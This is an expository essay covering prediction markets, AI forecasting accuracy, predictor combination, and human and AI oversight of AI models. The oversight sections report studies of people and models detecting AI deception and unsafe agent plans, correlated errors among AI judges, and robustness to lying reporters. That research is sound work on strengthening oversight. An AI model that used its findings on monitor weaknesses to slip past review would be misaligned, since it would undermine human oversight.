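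Suppose each trader sees one of two fair bits. If a contract pays $1 when the XOR of the bits is 1, every trader values it at $0.50, so the price stays there even though the two bits together determine the payoff. A contract that pays $1 only if both bits are 1 avoids this problem, because the traders can always agree on its value only when the payoff is certain. Anyone who sees a 0 values the contract at $0, so if the traders always agree and a 0 is possible, their common value must be $0 and the contract is certain to pay nothing. If a 0 is impossible, the contract is certain to pay $1.

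Ostrovsky proved that if a contract is separable and the traders' signals together determine its payoff, the price converges to that payoff as trading continues. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies in which no trader would gain by changing only their own. The price converges even if traders bluff or delay at first.

A contract that fails the test can still work well under a particular prior. In the earlier example, where the event happens only if exactly one of two signals is high, the payoff has the same form as XOR, but the first trader's move reveals their signal. The price starts at the prior of 0.64, and the first trader moves it to 0.8 after a high signal or to 0.53 after a low one. The second trader can infer the first signal from that price and then move the price to 0 or 1.

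A sponsor who doesn't know what the traders can observe usually can't tell whether a contract is separable. Galanis and Mikhalishchev prove that only two kinds of contract are separable no matter what each trader can observe. One pays one amount in a single possible situation and another amount in all the rest. The other pays its highest amount in one situation, its lowest in another and a middle amount in all the rest.

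In a model where traders can buy further signals during trading, any contract that pays a different amount in every situation will pool the traders' information if signals are cheap enough. But yes-or-no contracts usually pay the same amount in many situations. A contract of the XOR type can fail to pool information at any signal cost above zero, because for any such cost, some priors put the price so close to 0 or 1 that no signal is worth buying.

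### When traders hold back

Convergence in the long run doesn't help someone who needs the forecast today, and traders may profit from withholding their information for a while. The table shows the average reward for trading first and for trading second in two of the earlier examples, assuming each trader moves the price to their true belief.

| Signals | Trading first | Trading second |
|---|---|---|
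| Independent signals, each right 80% of the time | 0.193b | 0.126b |
| High and low signals, event when they differ | 0.039b | 0.615b |

In the first row, the signals are substitutes, so each trader wants to trade before the other and the information quickly reaches the price. In the second row, the signals are complements. The first trader earns almost nothing for revealing a signal that lets the second work out the answer, so both would rather wait.

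Kong and Schoenebeck give a short proof of a 2010 result by Yiling Chen and others on when traders should reveal their signals. Traders do best by revealing them as early as possible if the signals are independent given the outcome, and as late as possible if the signals are unconditionally independent. Chen and Waggoner later extended this result to broader definitions of substitutes, which traders reveal early, and complements, which they reveal late. When traders hold complements, the price may therefore be uninformative until just before the market closes. Kong and Schoenebeck also point to cases where a trader gains by revealing part of a single bit immediately and the rest at the end.

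### Who pays for the information?

In a prediction market with no sponsor to subsidize it, one trader's gain is another's loss. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey showed in 1982 that this can stop informed people from trading at all. If Alice offers to buy a contract from Bob at 60 cents, her offer is evidence that it is worth more than that. Bob should refuse if both are rational, share a prior and have no other reason to trade.

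Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz raised a related problem in 1980. If prices reflected all information, nobody would pay to gather it, because they could infer it from prices for free. But if nobody gathered information, prices would have none to reflect. Prices therefore cannot fully reflect information that is costly to gather.

The usual reply is that markets also attract *noise traders*, who bet for fun, out of loyalty or because they overestimate their own knowledge. On average, they lose money to informed traders. A sponsor's subsidy can also pay informed traders, but it buys only a limited amount of information.

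Suppose that b is $100 and that anyone can buy an independent signal that is right 80% of the time for $10. When the price is 0.5, the next signal is worth $19 to a trader on average, so someone buys it. At 0.8 or 0.2, it is worth $13, so someone still buys it. At 0.94 or 0.06, it is worth only $4.50, so nobody buys it, and the price stops moving even if thousands more signals are available. To attract one more buyer, the sponsor would have to raise b to about $220, which raises the maximum loss from $69 to about $153. Grossman and Stiglitz's objection therefore still applies in a milder form, since the price contains only as much information as someone is willing to pay for.

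### Markets against polls of forecasters

Prediction markets have a good record against single experts and simple averages. Yu and colleagues cite research inside companies in which expert forecasts had a mean squared error 25% higher than the markets'.

Pavel Atanasov and colleagues ran the best-known test of prediction markets against a stronger alternative in their 2017 paper *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*. In the forecasting tournament behind the Good Judgment Project, they randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or report probabilities in a poll. Over 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But polls of forecasters working in teams were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and extremized the result.

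The comparison was between a market and a statistically adjusted poll. The adjustments used past results to do much of what traders are supposed to do themselves, such as judging whose opinion deserves weight and how far to go beyond the average. In a 2022 follow-up, Atanasov and others found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between markets and team polls. Small groups of elite forecasters were more accurate than larger ordinary groups under both systems, so the choice of participants mattered more than the choice between markets and polls. Markets using Hanson's rule were more accurate than markets that matched buyers with sellers, especially on questions with little trading.

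ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasting, allows a more recent comparison because it also includes forecasts by 39 superforecasters from July 2024. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of this data, Dominus (2026) calculates that the superforecasters' median forecast had a squared error of 0.083 on 57 market questions, compared with 0.100 for the market price on the same day. The superforecasters had seen a price from ten days earlier, so their forecasts weren't independent of the market. The result suggests that skilled people can improve on a price they have seen, although 57 questions from a single day are weak evidence.

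### Can someone manipulate the price?

Traders pool information by inferring from the price what others know, so a trade based on no information can mislead them. Suppose someone who knows nothing pushes the price from 0.5 to 0.8. A second trader, with a favorable signal that is 80% accurate, treats the new price as evidence and moves it to 0.94. The right forecast is 0.8, because only the second trader had any information.

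If the true chance is 0.5, the manipulator loses 0.22b on average, or $22 with b at $100. Anyone who recognizes the mistake can collect this money by pushing the price back. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that manipulators can even make a market more accurate, because their losses reward others for becoming informed. But small distortions cost the manipulator much less, so they leave very little reward for anyone who corrects them. Moving the price from 0.50 to 0.55, for example, costs only 50 cents on average.

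Most early evidence suggested that markets recover quickly from manipulation. In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter paid some traders to distort the price, and the others compensated, so accuracy did not suffer. Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks in the 1990s and canceled them about 12 minutes later, and their effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. But in 2013, Cary Deck and colleagues found in the laboratory that well-funded traders whose only goal was to manipulate the price could destroy a market's ability to pool information.

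Historians have also found many real attempts to manipulate prediction markets, including by politicians who bet on themselves to look likely to win. But *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) points out that these cases rarely show whether the manipulation worked, because nobody knows what the price would have been without it.

They ran a randomized experiment to find out, using 817 markets on Manifold, a site where traders could donate their winnings to charity. In each market, they pushed the price up by 5 percentage points, pushed it down by 5 points or left it alone. They recorded prices every hour for the next 30 days and once more after 60 days.

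Other traders partly reversed the price changes caused by Rasooly and Rozzi's bets, mostly in the first week. But even after 60 days, prices were higher than they would otherwise have been where the two had bet that the event would happen, and lower where they had bet against it. Markets were harder to move if they had more traders, more trading volume or more comments, or if another site ran a market on the same question. The other site's price gives traders evidence that the manipulator hasn't affected.

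Manifold then introduced markets in a currency that traders could exchange for dollars. A follow-up experiment in those markets gave broadly similar results, so the lasting effect is not just a product of play money.

Several things could explain the difference from Camerer's result. Camerer withdrew the bets, and the outcomes of the races were known within minutes. Regular bettors may also have agreed on roughly what the odds should be, whereas traders facing an unusual question have little besides the price to go on. Rasooly and Rozzi also changed the price only slightly, so it still looked plausible. They suggest that a very large change might persuade fewer traders, so their results don't show that someone could hold a price at 0.9 when the evidence points to 0.5.

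### How do AI forecasters compare with the best people?

AI systems have quickly caught up with expert human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported an earlier round of ForecastBench results, in which GPT-4.5, then the best model, had a squared error of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

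In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning before giving a final answer. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

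Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all dated from 2024. The people and the newest systems had therefore answered different questions at different times, and the ranking depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard the questions were. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged this weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

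The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by giving professional forecasters and bots the same questions at about the same time. It compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots, chosen by their scores on other questions. For a yes-or-no event that happens, the bots' score is 100 × log(bots' probability / professionals' probability), so a negative score means the professionals did better.

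| Tournament | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026, the gap was about 0.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that this difference was far from statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

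According to Metaculus, the professionals in the spring tournament had three days per question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had an hour and a half, but the best of them still matched the professionals. In summer 2026, all 274 bots together scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten, so choosing which bots to include mattered more than including more of them.

As of December 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as leading human forecasters working as a team. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places midway through that summer's Metaculus Cup, an open competition.

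### Do AI forecasts improve on a market price?

A forecaster can match experts and still not beat a market. ForecastBench shows participants an earlier market price for each market question, so they could score well by copying it. Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price and none was significantly more accurate. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market price.

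The price on the due date was ten days newer than the one in the prompts, but this explains only part of the result. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price they were given would have scored 70.9, so the models lost accuracy by combining it with their own judgment.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *FORECASTGYM*, ran a more controlled test in which the models did not see the price. They took 150 open questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026 and saved web search results for each every two days. Once the outcomes were known, they gave four models the saved results and asked for forecasts as of each date. For the last date before each event, the squared errors on the 144 questions with outcomes were:

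| Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Mean of the four models | 0.219 |
| Best of the four models | 0.217 |
| 50% models, 50% market | 0.189 |
| 20% models, 80% market | 0.179 |
| Market price | 0.176 |

A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.208, still well behind the market.

The squared error of a blend is a quadratic function of the weight on the models, so these numbers determine the error at every weight. On the last date, even a very small weight on the models' mean would have made the market's forecast slightly worse. Across all the dates, a small weight would have made almost no difference. On these questions, the price already seems to have contained nearly everything useful in the models' average forecast, although earlier research had found that a blend could beat both a model and a crowd.

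The models' main problem was missing information. Their mean forecast was as well calibrated as the market price, but only about half as good at separating events that happened from those that didn't. On standard sports bets, which made up more than half of the cases, the models were within 0.004 of the market. Most of the gap came from other questions, such as album sales and review scores. One album had first-week sales of 61,000. The market price had implied a 99% chance of more than 50,000, while every search service returned projections of at most 46,000.

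Tao and colleagues had a model diagnose the cases where the forecasts were much less accurate than the market. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information missing from the search results as to misread evidence. In one misreading, models had information showing that the Panama Canal's limits allowed at most 226 transits in a week, but still put the chance of more than 225 at 43% to 60%, compared with the market's 6%. Because traders could use information that the models never received, the experiment compares whole systems for finding and using evidence, not the reasoning ability of models and people.

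A model without search is at a greater disadvantage. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models without search on Polymarket questions. The models' squared errors ranged from 0.183 to 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for always forecasting the share of events that happened.

Douven also tested models without search on 208 Manifold questions. The mean of fifteen models had a squared error of 0.266, about twice the market price's 0.132. That price was taken from August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended. By then 156 of the questions had closed, so the comparison used their final prices, which exaggerates the market's lead. A better comparison uses the models whose training data ended in September 2024, when only 27 questions had closed. The market price from that date had a squared error of 0.204, while the three GPT models in this group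 had errors of 0.328 to 0.347.

A forecaster who is less accurate than the market overall could still profit by knowing when the price is wrong. Tao and colleagues simulated a rule that bet on a model's forecast whenever it differed from the price by more than 5 percentage points and sold at the next date. The rule lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar, depending on the model, because prices tended to move further from the model's forecast. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was given the prices and chose its own trades, its forecasts improved, but they remained less accurate than the price and its trades made no significant profit.

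Models have done no better when trading with real money. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a 57-day trial in which all six leading models lost between 16% and 31% of their stake on Kalshi. Their average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%. Trading results depend on the size and timing of bets as well as on forecasting skill, so the trial is weaker evidence about accuracy than the squared errors are.

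The models did beat the market on some questions. One was whether a new release would get an average review score above 90. When scores above that level appeared online, the models' forecasts rose sharply while the market price stayed below 0.5. The final score was above 90. A blend that gives the models the same weight on every question can't take full advantage of such cases. That would require recognizing when a model's forecast reflects information that the traders have missed.

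## What can a weaker predictor add to a much stronger one?

A less accurate predictor can sometimes add to a stronger one because it may have evidence that the stronger one lacks, although the models that Tao and colleagues tested could not improve on the market price. How much the weaker predictor can add depends on the size of its errors and how closely they correlate with the stronger predictor's errors. We assume for now that both predictors report honestly.

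### The best weights

Suppose two predictors estimate the same quantity and each one's errors average out to zero. The stronger predictor's errors have a standard deviation of s₁, the weaker predictor's have a larger one, s₂, and the two errors have correlation r. If the weaker predictor gets a weight of w and the stronger gets 1 − w, the combined estimate has an expected squared error of

(1 − w)²s₁² + w²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)rs₁s₂.

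Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight,

w = (s₁² − rs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂).

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors, so it is positive. The weaker predictor therefore gets a positive weight only if r < s₁/s₂. *Forecast combinations* credits this method to Bates and Granger, who published it in 1969.

The table shows the results for s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 5. The stronger predictor alone has a squared error of 1.

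| Correlation | Best weight on the weaker predictor | Squared error, best weights | Squared error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.038 | 0.96 | 6.50 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 7.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.071 | 0.89 | 7.75 |
| 0.9 | −0.206 | 0.28 | 8.75 |

If two predictors have uncorrelated errors and the weaker one's are five times as large, the best weighted average gives the weaker one 1/26 of the weight. This cuts the squared error by about 4% compared with using the stronger predictor alone, while an equal average multiplies it by 6.5. If the weaker predictor's errors were ten times as large, the best weighting would cut the squared error by only about 1%. An equal average beats the stronger predictor only if the weaker one's errors are less than about 1.7 times as large.

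The weaker predictor is very useful in the last two rows, which may seem odd because its errors are highly correlated with the stronger one's. If its estimate is far above the stronger one's, both are probably too high, so the best estimate is slightly below the stronger one's. But this requires knowing the correlation well. Someone who used the weight for a correlation of 0.9 when the true correlation was 0.2 would have twice the squared error of the stronger predictor alone.

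If both predictors are calibrated and the stronger one sees everything the weaker one sees, r exactly equals the threshold s₁/s₂, so the weaker one's weight is zero and ignoring it loses no accuracy. Someone who doesn't know which predictor is better informed still faces the regret described earlier.

Many weak predictors can add more than one can. If all the errors are independent, 25 predictors with s₂ = 5 are together as accurate as the stronger one, and combining them with it cuts its squared error in half. If the weak predictors' errors are correlated at 0.3 with one another but uncorrelated with the stronger predictor's, even an unlimited number of weak predictors would cut its squared error by only about 12%.

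### A forecasting contest with unequal forecasters

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked people and language models which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. All the forecasters read the same summaries while fundraising was still open. The researchers scored each forecaster by the correlation between the forecast ranking and the final one, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

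| Forecaster | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 |
| Best of three MBA-trained investors | 0.45 |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |

Larger ensembles, including the top three models and all the models together, scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Only the pair of strong models scored higher, and that difference was not statistically significant.

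Better weights would not have made the investor's ranking useful. If rankings combine like ordinary scores, the result of 0.67 implies that the investor's ranking correlated at about 0.58 with Gemini's. At that correlation, the best combination would put about 5% of the weight on the investor's ranking and leave the combined score at 0.74.

However, nobody could have known beforehand that Gemini 2.5 Pro would do best. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, the models' scores correlated only about 0.54 with their earlier ranking. An ensemble can still make sense for someone who doesn't know which model is strongest.

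### The no-free-lunch theorem

Many decisions need a yes or a no, so a natural score is the share of correct answers. A calibrated party working alone does best by answering yes when its probability is above 1/2. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) study rules that turn several calibrated parties' probabilities into one answer in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They call a rule *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party under every information structure.

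This is a very low standard, but they prove that a reliable rule must always follow the same party, except when another party reports exactly 0 or 1, or when the chosen party reports exactly 1/2, a tie.

To see how the proof works, suppose the rule averages two probabilities and answers yes if the average is above 1/2. There are 32 patients of three types, A, B and C. The first party cannot tell A from B, and the second cannot tell A from C.

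| Type | Patients | Ill? | First party | Second party | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | No | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B | 27 | Yes | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| C | 2 | Yes | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 |

Both parties are calibrated, since 27 of the 30 patients of types A and B are ill, as are 2 of the 5 patients of types A and C. The rule always answers yes, so it is right about 29 patients, as is the first party. The second party is right about 30, because it correctly answers no for type A and is wrong only about type C.

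If we add 32 more patients for whom the parties' roles are reversed, each party is right about 59 of the 64 patients, but the rule is right about only 58.

The same construction works against any other rule. Unless a rule always follows the same party, it must overrule each party for some pair of reports. For each of these pairs, one can build a group of patients in which the rule is less accurate than the party it overrules and no more accurate than the other. The rule is then less accurate than both parties in a population that mixes the two groups.

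The loss is small in this example, but it can be large. In the earlier example with three voters, each voter was right 60% of the time, but the majority was right only 40% of the time.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't mean that combining usually fails. It also depends on measuring performance by the number of correct answers. As Peng and colleagues note, a plain average of probabilities never has a higher squared error than the worst party. But that guarantee helps little when one party is far stronger. In the first table, the equally weighted average always has a lower squared error than the weaker predictor's 25, but its error is at least 6.5 times the stronger predictor's.

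There are several ways around the theorem:

- **One party is certain.** A calibrated party that reports 0 or 1 is always right, so a rule can follow the stronger party unless the weaker one is certain. A report of 0.95 is not enough, because the event may be much less likely in the cases where the other party disagrees.
- **The information structure is known.** If the signals are independent given the outcome and the prior is known, for example, Bayes' rule gives the pooled-information forecast. Past cases with outcomes can also reveal when each party is more accurate.
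- **The parties exchange forecasts repeatedly.** The theorem covers rules that use a single report from each party, while later reports can reveal more evidence.

### When should a person overrule an AI model?

A fixed weight suits a weaker predictor whose evidence is equally useful in every case. A person who is usually less accurate than an AI model but sometimes notices something decisive should instead have the final say only in those cases, though they are hard to identify.

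Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define two useful quantities. The *opportunity* is the share of cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong. The *risk* is the share in which the AI is right and the person is wrong. A perfect chooser, who always picks a correct answer if there is one, beats the better of the two by whichever quantity is smaller. A real chooser catches only some fraction h of the opportunity and incurs some fraction f of the risk, which changes the AI's accuracy by

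h × opportunity − f × risk.

The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting unsafe plans by AI agents and detecting deception by AI models. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), and only Sonnet was right on 15.5% (the risk). A perfect chooser between the two would therefore have been right on 78.0%.

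This gap does not prove that people knew things the model didn't. On yes-or-no questions, someone who flipped a coin would be right on half of the AI's errors, giving an opportunity of about 17%. A perfect chooser benefits from lucky guesses, as in the test on Colombian law by Manrique and colleagues. The similar accuracy also resulted partly from the design, because the researchers picked tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. A stronger model leaves less opportunity, since the opportunity can never exceed the model's error rate.

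Shi, Christ and colleagues then tested *routers*, rules that choose between the human and AI answers case by case, mostly by comparing confidence. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best router for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone.

One reason is that Sonnet's stated confidence was only a rough guide to its accuracy. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer from Sonnet, the correct one has the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even a good estimate of the AI's chance of error would not be enough, because questions that are hard for the AI may be just as hard for people.

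In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested people and an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. They ran the fact-checker up to 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, and a majority of human raters was right on 80.6%. Using the human answer whenever the AI's confidence was 62% or lower raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

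This worked because people were more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence (71.3% compared with 60.5%). The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated, but a range of other cutoffs also helped.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, got a much smaller gain on a wider range of questions. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and a human majority answered 49.9% correctly. The best router reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers out of 952 than GPT-5-mini alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

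People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The AI was 19 points more accurate overall, so it was right and people wrong on about 28%. To break even, a router choosing between them had to send people a fraction of the first group more than three times as large as the fraction it sent them of the second. On a subset of questions chosen for low AI confidence, the AI was still more accurate than people (37.7% versus 28.4%), so low confidence was not a good reason to ask a person.

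The AI's confidence was least useful for detecting deception, where it did no better than chance at separating the AI's correct answers from its errors. But these tasks were among the most promising for human judgment. In one set of conversations, people were slightly more accurate than the AI. They tended to notice social manipulation, while the AI tended to notice technical threats, so a router that recognized the type of threat might do better than one that relied on confidence.

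All three studies used paid online raters, so experts might add more. But the results fit a broader pattern described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), where combining human and AI judgments helped when the human was stronger and hurt when the AI was stronger.

### When help makes people copy the AI

One can show people the AI's work before they answer, instead of choosing between finished answers. This can make people more accurate overall, but it can also stop them from being useful as a check on the AI.

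Shi, Christ and colleagues showed some raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation. On questions Sonnet got wrong, committee accuracy was 20.6% with this help and 36.7% without it. The opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7%. On questions Sonnet got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A second kind of help, in which Gemini broke each task into smaller parts, gave a similar result. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

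The raters often failed to choose a correct alternative even when they could see it. In one set of tasks on AI deception, Sonnet's first choice was sometimes wrong while another of its candidates was right. In these cases, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time, although they didn't know which candidate Sonnet preferred.

Jain and colleagues compared nine ways of helping raters on the sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence. When raters saw its reasoning and verdict, they did very well if the verdict was right but worse than unaided raters if it was wrong. Showing them two opposing arguments avoided this over-reliance but didn't improve their accuracy.

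Showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not fall where it was wrong. Using the majority verdict of these raters for the low-confidence sentences raised the whole system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

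In a later round, the raters had more practice and were more accurate without help. The evidence no longer improved their answers, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made those answers less accurate. Using the AI's confidence to choose between the human and AI answers still helped, giving an overall accuracy of 90.3%.

People who don't simply copy a forecast can still misuse it by counting shared evidence twice, as the radiologists did in the study by Agarwal and colleagues. Amin and colleagues model this mistake. If the person and the AI have both seen the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, and the prior is 1/2, double counting raises the person's average squared error from 0.160 to 0.180.

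In their model, the best arrangement depends on how much the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's. If the overlap is small, a person with AI help can do better than either alone. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes the person worse, and only a more capable one helps. If it is large, the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone. In every case, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving while people continue to count shared evidence twice, but someone who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI alone.

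### Can AI models check one another?

A second AI model is cheaper than a human reviewer and may be more accurate, but it may also make the same errors as the first model. In the study by Shi, Christ and colleagues, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models, Sonnet and Gemini. Always choosing the better of two predictions would also have given better results with a person and a model than with the two models.

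Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how similar two models are with

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew an answer at random from its stated probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each give the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on average, and the questions have four options. By chance, both would pick the correct answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time. If they agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

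The researchers then had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct, without showing them the right answers. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored only 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. A likely reason is that judges don't recognize mistakes they would make themselves. Using a judge from another company does not fully solve this, because models from different companies can also be similar.

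Differences between models can be valuable in training. In *weak-to-strong training*, a small model labels examples and a larger model learns from the labels. The larger model can end up more accurate than its teacher. Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, with these average results:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Large model before training | 75.1% |
| Small model that supplies the labels | 79.2% |
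| Large model trained on those labels | 82.5% |
| Large model trained on the correct answers | 86.3% |
| Perfect chooser between the small model and the large model trained on correct answers | 89.2% |

The large model improved more on tasks where it differed more from the small one. Some of the improvement came from knowledge that only the small model had. The small model correctly answered some questions that the large model got wrong even after training on correct answers. When trained on the small model's labels instead, the large model got 42% of these questions right.

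The last row again counts lucky guesses, so it probably overstates how much the small model could add. The small model also started out more accurate than the large one, because it had already been trained on each task. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a teacher much less accurate than its student can add.

Studies from 2026 suggest that shared errors remain a serious problem for panels of AI judges. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, one can estimate the number of independent votes they are worth as

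k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

Using a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge, and finds that the two tend to make the same errors. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

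Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when the forecasters have no blind spots in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 questions and contrasts it with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. But on yes-or-no questions, an unlikely outcome tends to push all forecasters' errors in the same direction. Even two forecasters with independent signals that are each right 80% of the time have an error correlation of 0.64. The models may well have shared blind spots, but 0.77 exaggerates them.

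Weaker models might make a panel more diverse. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that leading models judged more accurately than open-weight models on one benchmark, but that their errors were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, and adding five weaker open-weight models raised this to 3.8.

The larger panel was not necessarily more accurate. By the formula above, adding five coin flips to the six leading models would also have raised the number to about 5, because a coin's errors are uncorrelated with those of the other judges. Testing whether the weaker judges help would require comparing the panels' accuracy on cases with known answers, and the weaker judges' votes should probably count for less than the others.

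## How much damage can false reports do?

A report can mislead because of noise, a fixed bias or a deliberate lie. Noise pushes forecasts up as often as down, so averaging reduces it. Averaging doesn't remove a fixed bias, such as a doctor's habit of putting every risk 10 points too high, but anyone with enough past cases can measure the bias and subtract it. Lies are harder to deal with because a liar can tailor each report to the combining rule, the other reports and perhaps the true answer. The choice of combining rule affects how much harm a lie can do.

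### One false report

In a plain average of n reports, changing one report from 0 to 1 moves the result by 1/n. A single false report can therefore move an average of five reports by at most 0.2, and an average of a hundred by at most 0.01.

The log-odds pool has no such limit. Suppose four honest parties report 0.7, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.8, and a liar adds a fifth report. The plain average never falls below 0.61, whatever the liar reports. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.39 if the liar reports 0.001, 0.14 if the liar reports one in a million, and exactly 0 if the liar reports 0. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect" and counts it as an advantage because it lets every member rule out an outcome, but that includes a single liar.

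The same sensitivity is useful when everyone is calibrated, because a report near 0 then reflects very strong evidence. But Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, show that if experts can report anything, no method of learning the pool's weights can guarantee a good result under a logarithmic score, because one extreme lie can cause a larger loss than all the later rounds can make up for. They can give a guarantee for their method only by assuming that the experts are at least roughly calibrated.

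Raising every report below 1% to 1% would limit the damage. In the example with five reports, the log-odds pool could not then fall below 0.51. But an honest party with good evidence for a much smaller probability could not convey it.

### Dropping the extremes

The *truncated mean* discards the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. The reports 0.7, 0.75, 0.8, 0.8 and 0 average 0.61. Dropping the highest and the lowest leaves 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8, which average 0.75, close to the four honest reports' average of 0.76.

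A report of 0.7 from the liar would have done the same damage. Even a report of 1 would raise the truncated mean only to 0.78. In general, if there are at most k liars, every report left after trimming lies between the lowest and highest honest reports. A liar can still shift the result within that range, so trimming works best when the honest parties nearly agree.

### How many liars can a panel tolerate?

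Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, work out the best possible rules for a simple panel in which n experts each answer yes or no. The honest experts are all equally accurate, but whoever combines the answers doesn't know how their errors are correlated. A share γ of the experts are liars who know the true answer, see the honest reports and coordinate their own. The benchmark is someone who sees only the honest reports and knows how the honest experts' errors are correlated.

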